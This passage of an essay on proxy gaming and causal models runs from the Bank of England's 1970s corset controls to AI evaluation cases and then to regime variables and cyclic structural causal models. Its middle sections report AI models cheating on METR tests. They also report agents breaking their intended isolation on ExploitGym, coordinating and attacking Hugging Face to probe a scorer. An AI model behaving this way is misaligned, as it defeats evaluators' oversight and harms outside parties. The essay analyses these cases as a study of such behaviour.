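Unlike evolutionary algorithms, which try changes blindly, banks employ people to look for profitable ways around a rule. The surge of money that had made Goodhart's equation fail continued in 1973, when bank lending to the private sector grew by 33 percent and the broad money measure M3 by 28 percent. Banks financed the loans by bidding for large deposits in the wholesale money markets.

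The Bank of England responded in December 1973 with a set of penalties nicknamed the corset. It was in force during three periods up to June 1980, and the Bank later reviewed it in *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982). A bank whose interest-bearing eligible liabilities (essentially its interest-bearing sterling deposits) grew faster than a set rate had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England, which paid no interest on it.

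From November 1974, a bank that exceeded its limit had to hand over 5 percent of the excess up to 3 percent above the limit, 25 percent of the excess between 3 and 5 percent above, and 50 percent of anything beyond that. In the top band, a bank that took in another £100 could lend only £50 of it. If it was paying depositors 13 percent, the money it could lend cost it 26 percent.

In the implied graph, the penalty affects how banks bid for deposits, which affects the quantity of deposits, which in turn affects broad money. Officials cared about broad money because of its supposed effect on spending and prices. The graph has no path from credit to spending that bypasses the banks' balance sheets.

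Banks and their customers used several such paths, and the best documented is the "bill leak". When a company wants to borrow, its bank guarantees a bill, which is the company's written promise to pay on a certain date, instead of taking a deposit and making a loan. The company sells the bill to an investor who would otherwise have held a deposit at the bank. The investor then holds something about as safe and as easy to turn into cash as a deposit. The guarantee does not count as a deposit, so it appears in neither the controlled quantity nor sterling M3, the measure for which the government published targets from December 1976.

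The Bank of England estimated the value of the bills held outside the banking system as follows.

| Corset in force | Before | Highest figure reported | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 1973 to Feb 1975 | £350 million | £500 million | £320 million (late 1976) |
| Nov 1976 to Aug 1977 | £320 million | £430 million | £150 million (early 1978) |
| June 1978 to June 1980 | £150 million | nearly £2,700 million | under £500 million |

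The total rose each time the controls were on and fell after they came off. This happened three times, so coincidence is a poor explanation, particularly for the third period, when the total increased about eighteenfold.

The scheme left out these bills, but officials already knew about them. Bills were in use in varying amounts before the corset, so the records showed them, and dealers worked out their own "adjusted" money figures from published data. The Bank considered bringing bills under the controls but thought it would not help. If it had done so, it argued, large companies might have lent to each other directly or issued similar bills without a bank's guarantee, and both would have been harder to measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan's designer can adjust the reward once the list of actions is complete, but in the Bank's view closing one route would have added others to the list.

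The banks also changed their response to the policy after the first period, when they came to expect the corset to return. Each bank's limit depended on its recent level of deposits, so a bank could get a higher limit by raising its deposits in advance. Between July 1977 and June 1978, while the controls were off, the controlled deposits grew by 21 percent and sterling M3 by 14 percent. This is the kind of altered mechanism Lucas described, because it came from the banks' expectations about policy. The Bank of England countered this behavior by basing the 1978 limits on average deposits over a six-month period that had already ended.

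The government opened another route when it abolished exchange controls in October 1979, after which British residents could deposit and borrow sterling at banks abroad that the corset did not cover. The Governor asked British banks not to use this route, but he had no authority over foreign ones. The amounts seem to have been modest, with sterling deposits abroad rising from around 1 percent of domestic deposits to 2 percent.

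Business came back after the corset ended. In the month to mid-July 1980, the bill leak shrank by £1,000 million and the controlled deposits grew by about 14 percent. Sterling M3 rose by more than 5 percent that month, and officials had considerable difficulty telling returning business from new growth.

The Bank judges that the corset largely succeeded in containing wholesale deposits and in discouraging customers from borrowing on overdraft to redeposit the money at a higher rate. It also admits that nobody can know what would have happened without the scheme, because each activation came with other measures, such as higher interest rates or spending cuts. The figures for bills are firmer evidence than any estimate of the scheme's total effect. They show that part of the improvement in the recorded numbers was cosmetic, but not how large that part was.

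### A test score with three values

In 2026, designers ran into this problem while testing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the causal graph behind this measure, a model's ability and a task's difficulty determine whether the model succeeds, so anyone who knows the difficulty can infer the ability from the results.

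METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol's result therefore depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
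|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

The simple graph lacks a variable for weaknesses in the test, with an arrow into success. This variable plays the same role as L, the leaked answers, except that here the evaluators could often see when the model had exploited a weakness. Even then, what the result measures depends on how those runs are scored. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which may be false, while counting them as successes measures how well the model gets passing results by any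 means.

Discarding the runs leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, so it is not the neutral choice it appears to be. The positivity problem arises again here, because if the model cheated in every attempt at a task, there are no honest attempts to average. The remaining data constrain the estimate so little that its upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

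METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly beyond its competitors. Those scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also thinks that its prompts and the wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

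METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in a November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In the update's full title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks extend the range over which the measure works, but evaluators still have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated.

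### Agents that were supposed to be alone

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can exploit a given software weakness. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used an unreleased model. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thinks their main motive was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

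The evaluators' graph had a chain for each agent, from its ability through its work to its score, with no arrows between chains. The evaluators also assumed that every task had a solution. In fact, the agents shared a software service that was not designed to keep its users apart, and some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

The graph did not list the shared service as a variable, and the agents used it to add arrows from one chain to another. The impossible tasks removed the arrow from honest work to a legitimate pass. In the toy model of the ten omitted routes, this corresponds to a school where teaching adds nothing to the score, so any other route with a positive yield beats teaching. METR found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

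New arrows of this kind also make the statistics less reliable. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,200 agents, each of which passes with probability one half. If they work independently, the standard error of the pass rate is 1.4 percentage points. If the correlation between any two agents' results is 0.1, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + 1,199 × 0.1, or about 121, and the standard error is 16 percentage points. These standard errors are not from the incident, but they illustrate how much an evaluator relies on the absence of arrows between agents.

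The agents also had a wrong model of the scorer. They assumed it would check how they had reached an answer, and they spent a great deal of effort trying to get around this check. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented it. An optimizer can therefore search for unlisted routes because it misunderstands the proxy, and someone who knows how the scorer works may not foresee that search.

METR has good evidence of the incident's scale and weaker evidence of its details. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report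 notes otherwise.

### How often does this happen?

These cases were recorded because they surprised someone, so they don't show how common such routes are. An engineer whose circuit works as the textbook predicts has no reason to report it as a discovery. Five striking cases would be easy to find whether routes missing from the designers' models turned up in one project in ten or one in ten thousand.

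Even the cases with a denominator don't yield a rate. Bird and Layzell report that 10 of 20 runs succeeded, but not how many of the others produced radios. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that joined the message exchange were at most 6 percent of them. Those agents did not each make a separate discovery, because one agent set up the main message board and the others found it. METR mentions that agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, so the exchange began at least twice. A handful of discoveries among tens of thousands of agents is a low rate per agent, but one discovery drew in hundreds of others.

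Some researchers have started to measure directly how often models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reported in October 2026 on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Its estimated probabilities of cheating range from 11 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for xAI's Grok, which suggests that the frequency depends heavily on the optimizer and not just on flaws in the task. However, CheatBench is designed to catch cheating, so its rates may not match those in ordinary work, and it can count only the shortcuts that its authors know how to recognize. Mantas Mazeika, one of those authors, told IT Brew that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps.

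The cases also differ in how strongly they count against causal graphs themselves. OpenAI's omissions were largely configuration errors. A list of every service the agents could reach would have included the shared one, and that service's documentation would have shown that it did not separate users. The impossible tasks would have been harder to find, since METR notes that it is not always easy to tell whether a weakness can be exploited. The Bank of England had the bills on its list and chose not to control them. Thompson's circuit is the hardest to blame on carelessness, because a designer working on paper would have needed equations for how every piece of metal and silicon in the chip interacted, which Thompson considered impractical.

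## Can the graph be enlarged to include the changes?

A defender of fixed graphs can reply that these designers drew their graphs too small. If Mateusz is right that nobody can change a causal diagram by intervening on its nodes, the designers can add whatever variable is missing. This works for any change that someone foresees, and one extra variable is often enough to represent it.

### A variable that switches arrows on and off

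Suppose the designer of the school's scheme worries that teachers will invent marks. Let R be 0 for a pupil whose teacher marks the paper honestly, and 1 for a pupil whose teacher writes in a score of c without looking at the paper:

M := (1 − R)(G + U_M) + Rc

If R is 0, this is the old equation. If R is 1, the first term disappears, so the score is c and skill no longer affects it. R is a regime variable, so its value determines which mechanism or set of arrows is in force. The arrow from G to M stays in the graph for both values of R, and the equation determines whether it has any effect.

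With c = 3, setting R to 1 for every pupil gives the same mean score (3) and mean skill (0) as do(M = 3). The intervention is now a value of an ordinary variable, so it can have causes. For example, if teachers invent marks only for pupils of below-average skill, the graph needs an arrow from G to R, and the pupils with invented marks have a mean skill of about −1.1. An analyst who saw only that figure might conclude that inventing marks lowers pupils' skill. The enlarged graph prevents this mistake because it distinguishes observing R = 1 from setting it.

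The changes in the earlier table fit the same pattern. Let H be 1 if pupils do their homework, Q be 1 if lessons drill the test's question formats, and D be 1 if teachers dictate the answers. L still measures how much of the answer key a pupil has seen, and P is 1 if the school has the program that displays it. Two equations then cover every row:

- G := (0.4 + 0.6H)T + U_G
- M := (1 − D)(G + QT + 4PL) + 10D + U_M

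Neither equation changes if homework stops or if teachers drill, dictate or leak. For example, with ten units of teaching and no homework, mean skill is still 4. Modularity holds again, and the designer can compute in advance what a head who cares only about scores will do.

The model also gives answers for combined changes, but they depend on how the designer wrote the formula. If pupils see ten units of leaked answers and teachers also dictate, the mean score is 10, because 4PL is inside the bracket that dictation switches off. If pupils who have seen the key can improve on what the teacher dictates, 4PL belongs outside the bracket and the mean score is 50. The school's records can't show which formula is right, because nobody in them leaked or dictated anything. The four on/off variables H, Q, D and P allow 16 combinations, and each one that matters needs either data or an assumption.

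### Altering a mechanism without fixing a value

Optimizers often change a mechanism without fixing a variable. An intervention like do(M = 3) discards the equation for M, while a soft intervention replaces it with another equation in which M may still depend on its causes. For example, pupils stopping their homework is a soft intervention on skill, because teaching still affects skill, but less than before.

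The difference matters to anyone who reads the scores afterward. The table compares do(M = 3) with two soft interventions on marking.

| Marking | Equation | Mean score | Expected skill of a pupil who scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | M := G + U_M | 0 | 2 |
| Invented | M := 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Generous by 3 points | M := G + 3 + U_M | 3 | 0 |
| Careless, so luck counts double | M := G + 2U_M | 0 | 1 |

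With both invented and generous marks, a score of 3 indicates average skill. But with generous marks, a score of 6 indicates a skill of 2, so the test still ranks pupils as well as before, and anyone who knows about the 3 extra points can subtract them. Invented marks contain no information about skill to recover. Careless marking doesn't change the average, so a designer who watches only the mean score won't notice it.

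Soft interventions and regime variables describe the same events. Setting R to 1 is an ordinary intervention on R in the larger graph and an intervention on the mechanism of M in the smaller graph without R. An analyst can use a regime variable to model what causes the change, or a soft intervention to avoid having to specify the cause.

One proposal in the philosophy of science extends this idea to large claims about society, such as the claim that a region's healthcare infrastructure explains how many infants die there. The proposal treats this as a claim about the coefficients of a causal model. Better infrastructure might, for example, reduce the harm of living far from a clinic. Asking what would happen under a different social structure then means asking what the same model would produce with different coefficients. The researcher can represent this by adding a policy variable to the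 equations, so that they match the observed system when the policy is off and describe the imagined one when it is on. H plays the role of the policy variable in the equation for skill.

The exercise forces people to be precise about which change they mean. Suppose a minister asks what would happen if teaching were twice as effective. For a pupil who does homework, a unit of teaching adds 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 point of skill. Doubling the 0.4 raises this to 1.4, doubling the 0.6 raises it to 1.6, and doubling both raises it to 2. For a pupil who does no homework, the same three changes give 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. The minister could mean any of these three interventions, and a school that carried out one could completely miss the target of another.

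### Nodes for the mechanisms themselves

An ordinary SCM does not represent what determines its coefficients, so it is a poor fit for an optimizer, which chooses its behavior in response to how the rest of the system works. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives each variable a second node that represents its mechanism. Arrows between these extra nodes show which mechanisms would change if others did.

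In the school example, if the final mark is M + wN, where N is the test whose answers never leak, the head leaks answers when w is less than 3 and teaches when w is greater than 3. The weight w belongs to the mechanism for the final mark, and the head's way of dividing effort is another mechanism. Raising w from 2 to 4 changes how the head divides effort, so the enlarged graph has an arrow from the marking mechanism to the effort mechanism. It has no arrow from the marking mechanism to the mechanism for luck, which stays the same however the school weights the tests. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Lucas's θ(λ), where people's habits depend on the government's policy rule, corresponds to an arrow of the same kind.

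A designer can look for these arrows by changing one mechanism and watching the others, but this test can miss an arrow if the designer tries too narrow a range of values. The head responds to the marking rule only when the weight is above 3, so a designer who tries weights of 0, 1 and 2 will see it leak every time and may conclude that it doesn't respond at all.

The head's sensitivity to w is also a mechanism. A bribe or a new head could change it, so it could have its own node, and so could whatever governs the bribe. The modeler has to stop adding nodes somewhere, and whatever lies beyond that point is fixed in the model.

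### Models that move from one graph to another

An alternative is to let the model contain several graphs and represent when the system moves between them. Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024), in *Systems with Switching Causal Relations*, call this a meta-causal model. Their opening example is an agent A that follows an agent B. The usual graph has an arrow from B to A because B's position causes A's. But the arrow exists only because A has a policy of following, and it would vanish if A stood still. At the higher level, they therefore count A's policy as the root cause, though they accept both answers as valid.

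They also concede that comparing A's position under the two policies would show, without any new theory, that the policy has an effect. Their argument for the higher level relies on prevention. If two locks hold a door shut, opening one leaves the door shut, so comparing outcomes doesn't show that the lock had any effect. But the causal structure has changed, because the door now depends on the other lock alone.

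The program that displays leaked answers works like the first lock. Installing it changes no scores until someone leaks the answers, so an inspector who monitors scores would find nothing until then, while one who tracks which arrows are active could object before the first leak.

The model starts with N variables and a list of arrow types, such as "raises", "lowers" and "no arrow". The identification function uses the current state of the world to assign a type to each ordered pair of variables. The resulting N × N matrix is the meta-causal state. The model is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a finite number of states and moves between them according to its inputs. Its states are these matrices, and its input is the state of the world.

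Suppose the school's teachers start dictating after any year in which the mean score is below 5, and stop when inspectors visit. The machine has an honest state, in which the entries for T → G and G → M are both "raises", and a dictating state, in which the entry for G → M is "no arrow". If the school does four units of teaching, the mean score is 4 in the first year, which moves the machine to the dictating state. The mean score is then 10 every year until the inspectors come, however much the pupils know.

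Types matter because two different states can have the same arrows. In a game of tag, each player's position affects the other's, no matter who is chasing. Willig and colleagues tell the two states apart by the direction of movement, so A is chasing if its velocity points toward B. When A tags B, the types "chasing" and "escaping" swap, but the arrows stay the same.

They also prove that a regime variable is enough if the matrix never changes while the system is running, meaning that every transition of the machine leads back to the state it came from. An ordinary SCM with one extra outside variable can then represent the same types. The school's R meets this condition if each pupil's marking regime is settled before the test. Willig and colleagues hope to find a weaker condition. One obstacle is that a type such as "raises" doesn't specify the exact equation, so setting the extra variable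 from outside might produce behavior that doesn't match the real process.

Willig and colleagues use stress as an example of a model that goes beyond a regime variable. A person's stress in one period is a steep S-shaped function of 0.95 times last period's stress plus half the current outside pressure. The curve pushes low values lower and high values higher. Someone who starts at 0.2 and has a single period of outside pressure at 0.6 goes to 0.41, then 0.15, then about 0. If the pressure is 0.8, the same person goes to 0.74, then 0.96, then about 1, and stays there without further pressure. They assign the two outcomes to different meta-causal states. Because the same equations govern both, the state is only a descriptive label, and nobody can intervene on it directly.

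They take this as proof that meta-causal models extend beyond conventional SCMs. The claim depends on what counts as conventional. The stress equations are ordinary ones, and an analyst who treats each period's stress as a separate variable can compute both outcomes from a fixed acyclic graph. The matrix is a useful summary, since a doctor can see from it that relief will last only if it brings the patient below the tipping point, but it doesn't add an outcome that the equations could not produce.

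### Learning the larger graph

A model that contains several graphs is harder to learn from data than a single graph, because the analyst usually doesn't know which graph produced which observation. Willig and colleagues tested this with only two variables. They generated about 500 points from each of one to four noisy straight-line relationships, then removed the labels that showed which relationship produced each point. Their algorithm had to estimate the number of relationships or return no answer. They ran it on 100 datasets for each true number of relationships.

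| True number of relationships | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 68 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 92 |

The algorithm is conservative, but it is nearly useless with four relationships, even though each supplied hundreds of points. Willig and colleagues say they see no obvious way to extend it to whole graphs, where the arrows, the equations and the assignment of points to states are all unknown.

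*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner experiment. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, so an agent that meets both locked and unlocked doors might think the laws of the world keep changing. The paper's Meta-Causal Graph contains one causal graph for each hidden condition and a mapping from what the agent observes to the condition that applies. The agent earns a reward for visiting situations where it is unsure which arrows exist, and it tests arrows by intervening. To determine the direction of every arrow, it needs, for each one, an experiment that intervenes on exactly one of the two variables the arrow connects.

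In a simulated environment, their agent predicted outcomes in unfamiliar states with 63 percent accuracy on the task where it had the clearest advantage, compared with 58 percent for the best rival method. That gap is small relative to the reported spreads of about 14 and 10 percentage points. On a related task, the two methods scored 52 and 51 percent. Both were much more accurate than plain neural networks, which scored between 29 and 36 percent.

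One of the theory's two assumptions is that the Meta-Causal Graph itself never changes, just as the original, smaller graph was assumed not to change. Because locks are part of the world from the start, the agent can learn that doors are sometimes locked. But if another agent takes the door off its hinges, the learned mapping will assign the scene to whichever known condition it most resembles, at least until further training, because the mapping always picks the nearest of a limited number of stored examples.

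The other assumption is that a single graph learned from data pooled across all the conditions will contain exactly the arrows that appear in at least one of them. Pooling can add arrows that appear in none. Suppose some classes get 3 extra units of teaching and also 3 extra points from a generous marker. Among pupils of equal skill, teaching and score are independent within each type of class but not in the pooled data, because the pupils with more teaching also have the generous marker. A learner will therefore draw an arrow from T to M that exists in neither group. The assumption also covers only the conditions that contributed data. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent under these assumptions can recover the conditions in its data, up to their names, but the proof does not cover conditions that nobody has yet brought about.

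### What it costs to allow every arrow

A designer might try to avoid having to foresee the changes by allowing for every possible rewiring of the listed variables. The number of possible rewirings grows quickly with the number of variables. Five variables have 5 × 4 = 20 possible arrows, each present or absent, which gives 2^20 patterns.

| Variables | Possible arrows | Arrow patterns | Acyclic patterns |
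|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 25 |
| 4 | 12 | 4,096 | 543 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 29,281 |
| 6 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 3,781,503 |

If each possible arrow can be positive, negative or absent, five variables allow about 3.5 billion matrices. A machine that could move from any of the 29,281 acyclic patterns to any other would need a rule covering about 857 million pairs. In practice, nobody writes such a model. The designer keeps the few patterns that seem plausible, so the result again depends on what the designer can imagine.

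Instead of listing the patterns, the designer could draw a single graph that includes every arrow the optimizer might use, but this graph would be less informative because the missing arrows are what make a graph testable. The school's original graph has no arrow from T to M, so a designer can detect drilling by checking whether teaching and score are still independent given skill. Adding that arrow in advance removes the test, because the graph T → G → M with an extra arrow T → M is compatible with any pattern of correlations among the three variables.

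The same loss appears in the number of quantities to estimate. If five variables each have two possible values, a chain of four arrows needs 9 probabilities. An acyclic graph with every possible arrow needs 31, the same number as a complete table of how often each combination occurs, so it summarizes nothing. It does still imply that writing a mark into the register does not change skill, since no arrow runs from M to G. If the designer allows arrows in both directions, the graph no longer implies even that.

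Regime variables are a compromise, because they keep a sparse graph for each regime. As long as Q = 0, teaching and score should be independent given skill, and the old test still works. But someone has to record Q, and a head who gains from the drilling has little reason to report it. If Q is missing from the records, the designer again cannot tell whether the arrow is active.

Listing a variable also does not give the designer its coefficient. Suppose the designer thinks of leaked answers but has no idea how much they help, so that M := G + cL + U_M with c unknown. If c is less than 1, the head will put all ten units into teaching and mean skill will be 10. If c is greater than 1, the head will leak and mean skill will be 0. The model does not determine which will happen, but it shows that the outcome depends on whether c exceeds 1. The designer can test this by experiment, or avoid the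 question altogether by guarding the answers. The best argument for enlarging a graph by hand is probably that, even without numbers, it shows people what to test and what to guard.

The designer can add a variable X for "anything else that affects the score" and write M := G + X + U_M, which makes the list complete by definition. Nothing an optimizer does can contradict this equation, because X is whatever makes it true. For the same reason, the equation doesn't predict how large X will be, what the optimizer must do to change it, or whether skill will suffer.

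### Changing the list itself

Regime variables, soft interventions, mechanism nodes and matrices of types all start from a list of variables. R can cut the arrow from skill to score only because both are already on the list, and an N × N matrix has no entry for a variable outside the N. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) offers a clear way to describe this limit in its account of biological agency, which aims to separate living things that adjust within a fixed set of possibilities from those that alter the set.

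They describe a system at any moment with a probabilistic model made up of the variables and their possible values, the arrows between them, and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. They distinguish three modes of change. In Mode I, only the probabilities change. In Mode II, the arrows between the same variables change too. In Mode III, the list of variables changes, for example because an organism gains a new way to sense or act on its surroundings. They stress that the modes are alternatives, not steps on an evolutionary ladder.

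The school's changes can be sorted in this way, and the result depends on which list the designer started with.

| Event | If the list is T, G, M | If the list also has H, Q, D, P, L |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils stop doing homework | Mode I | H changes value |
| Lessons drill question formats | Mode II | Q changes value |
| Teachers dictate answers | Mode II | D changes value |
| Pupils see leaked answers | Mode III | L changes value |

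With the longer list, the model needs no change in any row. This is the strongest form of the defender's point, and it applies to the leak as much as to the homework. But the designer has to think of the extra variables first. A designer can search systematically for possible changes of Mode I and Mode II. With three variables, this means going through all six possible arrows and asking whether someone could create, cut or weaken each one. No similar procedure would lead the designer from T, G and M to L.

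López-Díaz and Gershenson find a similar limit in the mathematics. They have a standard probabilistic representation for Modes I and II, but they say that a complete mathematics of Mode III does not yet exist. Statisticians have models with no preset number of variables, but these may or may not help with an optimizer's routes.

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose measuring such changes as the rate of new links between what a system senses and how it acts. A link counts only if it was absent from the system's earlier repertoire, appears again in matched trials, depends on changes that the system itself maintains, and extends or reorganizes what the system can do while the system stays viable. They present the measure as preliminary and not yet validated. Applying it requires comparing the repertoire before and after a change, so it could confirm that an optimizer had gone beyond a designer's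 list only after that had happened.

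## What happens to the model when the optimizer closes a feedback loop?

An optimizer can cause trouble even when the designer has listed every variable. Suppose the head of the school persuades the ministry to fund schools according to their scores, and spends the money on teaching. This adds one arrow, from the score back to teaching, which closes a loop. The designer can no longer compute the variables in the order T, G, M, because teaching now depends on the score, which depends on skill, which depends on teaching.

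### Scores that pay for teaching

Let M be the school's mean score in a given year, and let x be the mean score it would get without the extra money. If each point of mean score brings in enough money for b units of teaching, and a unit of teaching still adds one point of skill and one point of score, then M = x + bM, so M = x/(1 − b).

A score that satisfies this equation is the score its own funding would produce. In practice, money takes time to arrive. Suppose this year's score determines the funding for next year's teaching, and the school starts without extra money, so its first score is x.

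| b | Score that solves the equation | Score in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x, and steady |
| 0.9 | 10x | 6.5x, still rising toward 10x |
| 1 | None, unless x is 0 | 10x, rising by x every year |
| 1.1 | −10x | 15.9x, rising faster every year |

The algebra in the last row is correct, but the school's score never reaches −10x unless it starts there. If x is 1, a score of −10 reduces the school's teaching by 11 units, and 1 − 11 = −10, so the same score recurs every year. From any other starting point, the gap between the score and −10x grows by 10 percent a year. The solution also has the wrong sign, since it implies that raising x lowers the score, while the actual scores climb until something outside the equation stops them, such as the ministry running out of money.

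The equation M = x + bM has exactly one solution for each x whenever b is not 1. If the ministry responds to last year's score, the process is stable, meaning that the score settles at that solution, only when b lies between −1 and 1. A negative b describes a ministry that sends extra money to weak schools. If b is −1.5, the solution is 0.4x, but the scores swing around it more and more widely: x, −0.5x, 1.75x, −1.63x. If the ministry instead uses the average of the last two years' scores, the swings die out and the score settles at 0.4x. The equation M = x − 1.5M is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the process is stable. Averaging doesn't help when b is 1.1, because the score then moves steadily away from the solution instead of swinging around it.

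The loop also changes the effect of each of the optimizer's routes. In the original graph, writing a 3 into the register for every pupil left mean skill at 0. If b is 0.5, the false marks now lead to 1.5 units of teaching, so mean skill rises to 1.5.

In this model, leaking answers raises even the pupils' skill more than teaching does whenever b is greater than 0.25. Suppose b is 0.9. A unit of teaching effort eventually adds 10 points to both skill and score. A unit of leaking adds 4 points to the score at first and 40 in the end, and the money those scores bring in pays for 36 units of teaching, so skill rises by 36.

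The conclusion depends on where the money comes from. If the ministry has a fixed budget, the school's 36 units of teaching come from other schools, which aren't in the graph. The conclusion also depends heavily on b. If b is 0.95 instead of 0.9, every long-run effect on the score doubles, so a small error in estimating a strong loop causes a large error in the forecast.

### Unrolling time

A modeler can remove the loop by giving each year its own copy of the variables. The score in year 1 affects teaching in year 2, which affects skill and then the score in year 2, which affects teaching in year 3. No arrow points back in time, so the graph is acyclic and the usual rules for interventions and independences apply. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, by Stephan Bongers, Patrick Forré, Jonas Peters and Joris Mooij, treats the processes behind feedback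 systems as normally acyclic over time, with loops appearing when a modeler approximates those processes or describes only the values at which they settle.

Unrolling makes the model much larger. Modeling thirty years of the school takes 90 variables and 89 arrows, while the loop had 3 of each. The designer needs a record for every year, and must either assume that b stays the same or estimate it separately for each year. The steps also have to be short enough to leave no loop inside them, so yearly steps fail if the ministry pays monthly. If the same teachers stay for decades, the noise terms of different years are no longer independent, so the graph needs more arrows or hidden variables to connect them.

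The intervention do(M = 3) is also ambiguous, because someone could set the score in any combination of years. With b at 0.5, adding 3 points to the marks in one year raises skill by 1.5 the next year, and that gain then halves each year. Adding 3 points every year eventually raises skill by 3 and keeps it there, because the funded teaching also raises real scores.

In return, the designer keeps the old check for drilling, which the loop would otherwise destroy. If all three noise terms are drawn independently each year, then without drilling, teaching and score are still independent among schools of equal skill in any one year. An analyst who has only each school's averages over thirty years can't use this check, because lucky scores bring in money for teaching, and in the averages this looks just like drilling. With b at 0.5 and no drilling, an extra unit of average teaching goes with about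 0.4 extra points of average score among schools of equal average skill.

### Solving the equations together

The alternative is to keep the loop and require all the equations to hold at once. A solution is a set of values that satisfies every equation for a given value of the noise. An acyclic model always has exactly one solution. Bongers et al. list six convenient properties of acyclic models and show that none holds for cyclic models in general.

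| In an acyclic model | In a cyclic model |
|---|---|
| The equations determine one distribution over the variables | They may allow none or several |
| This remains true after any intervention | An intervention can remove the solution or create more |
| A modeler can drop a variable and keep all predictions about the rest | Sometimes no smaller model makes the same predictions |
| The larger graph shows which arrows the smaller model can have | The smaller model may need an arrow that the larger graph does not imply |
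| d-separation gives valid independences | Variables it separates may be dependent |
| Setting a variable can affect only those its arrows lead to | It can affect others |

The first row needs only two variables. The equations x1 = x2 and x2 = x1 hold whenever x1 and x2 are equal, but x1 = x2 + 1 and x2 = x1 have no solution. These are the equations from the school example at b = 1, with x = 0 in the first pair and x = 1 in the second.

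For the second row, Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, an earlier version of the same work, give an example with three variables that also fits the school. Suppose score and teaching reinforce each other point for point, but the ministry subtracts a correction C that cancels the effect:

- M = T + e1
- T = M + C + e2
- C = −M + e3

The solution is T = e2 + e3 and M = e1 + e2 + e3, so scores stay within an ordinary range and show no sign of a runaway loop. If the head persuades the ministry to fix the correction at 1, the first two equations require e1 + e2 to be exactly −1. With normally distributed noise, this has probability zero, so the model has no solution. The head caused this by stopping the correction from varying, without adding an arrow or changing a coefficient. Fixing teaching at 1 as well restores a solution because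 it cuts the loop.

A model can also gain solutions. Take two equations without noise, where [x1 = 0] stands for 1 if x1 is 0 and for 0 otherwise:

- x1 = x1 + x1² − x2 + 1
- x2 = x2(1 − [x1 = 0]) + 1

If x1 is not 0, the second equation becomes x2 = x2 + 1, which is impossible. So x1 must be 0, which makes x2 = 1 and satisfies the first equation. The only solution is therefore (0, 1). If we set x1 to 1, the second equation again becomes x2 = x2 + 1, so there is no solution. If we instead set x2 to 5, the first equation reduces to x1² = 4, so x1 is either 2 or −2. The model does not determine which value x1 takes or how probable each one is.

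To choose between 2 and −2, a modeler has to add an account of how x1 changes over time. Suppose x1 starts at 0. If it moves continuously, at a rate equal to the gap between the two sides of its equation, x1² − 4, it falls to −2 and stays there. If it instead jumps to the value of the right-hand side at each step, it goes 0, −4, 8, 68 and never settles, even though the constraints are the same.

The last row of the table is perhaps the most surprising, because x1 determines x4 although no chain of arrows leads from x1 to x4. Let x1 be pure noise and let x4 = x3. The equation for x3 is x3 = x3, which allows any value, and the equation for x2 is x2 = x2(1 − [x1 = x3]) + 1, where the bracket is 1 if x1 equals x3 and 0 otherwise. If x1 and x3 differ, the last equation becomes x2 = x2 + 1, which is impossible. Every solution therefore has x3 = x1, and so x4 = x1. For example, setting x1 to 7 makes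 x4 equal to 7. Few real systems have a variable that its own equation leaves free, so this is more a mathematical problem than a practical one.

### What unique solvability restores

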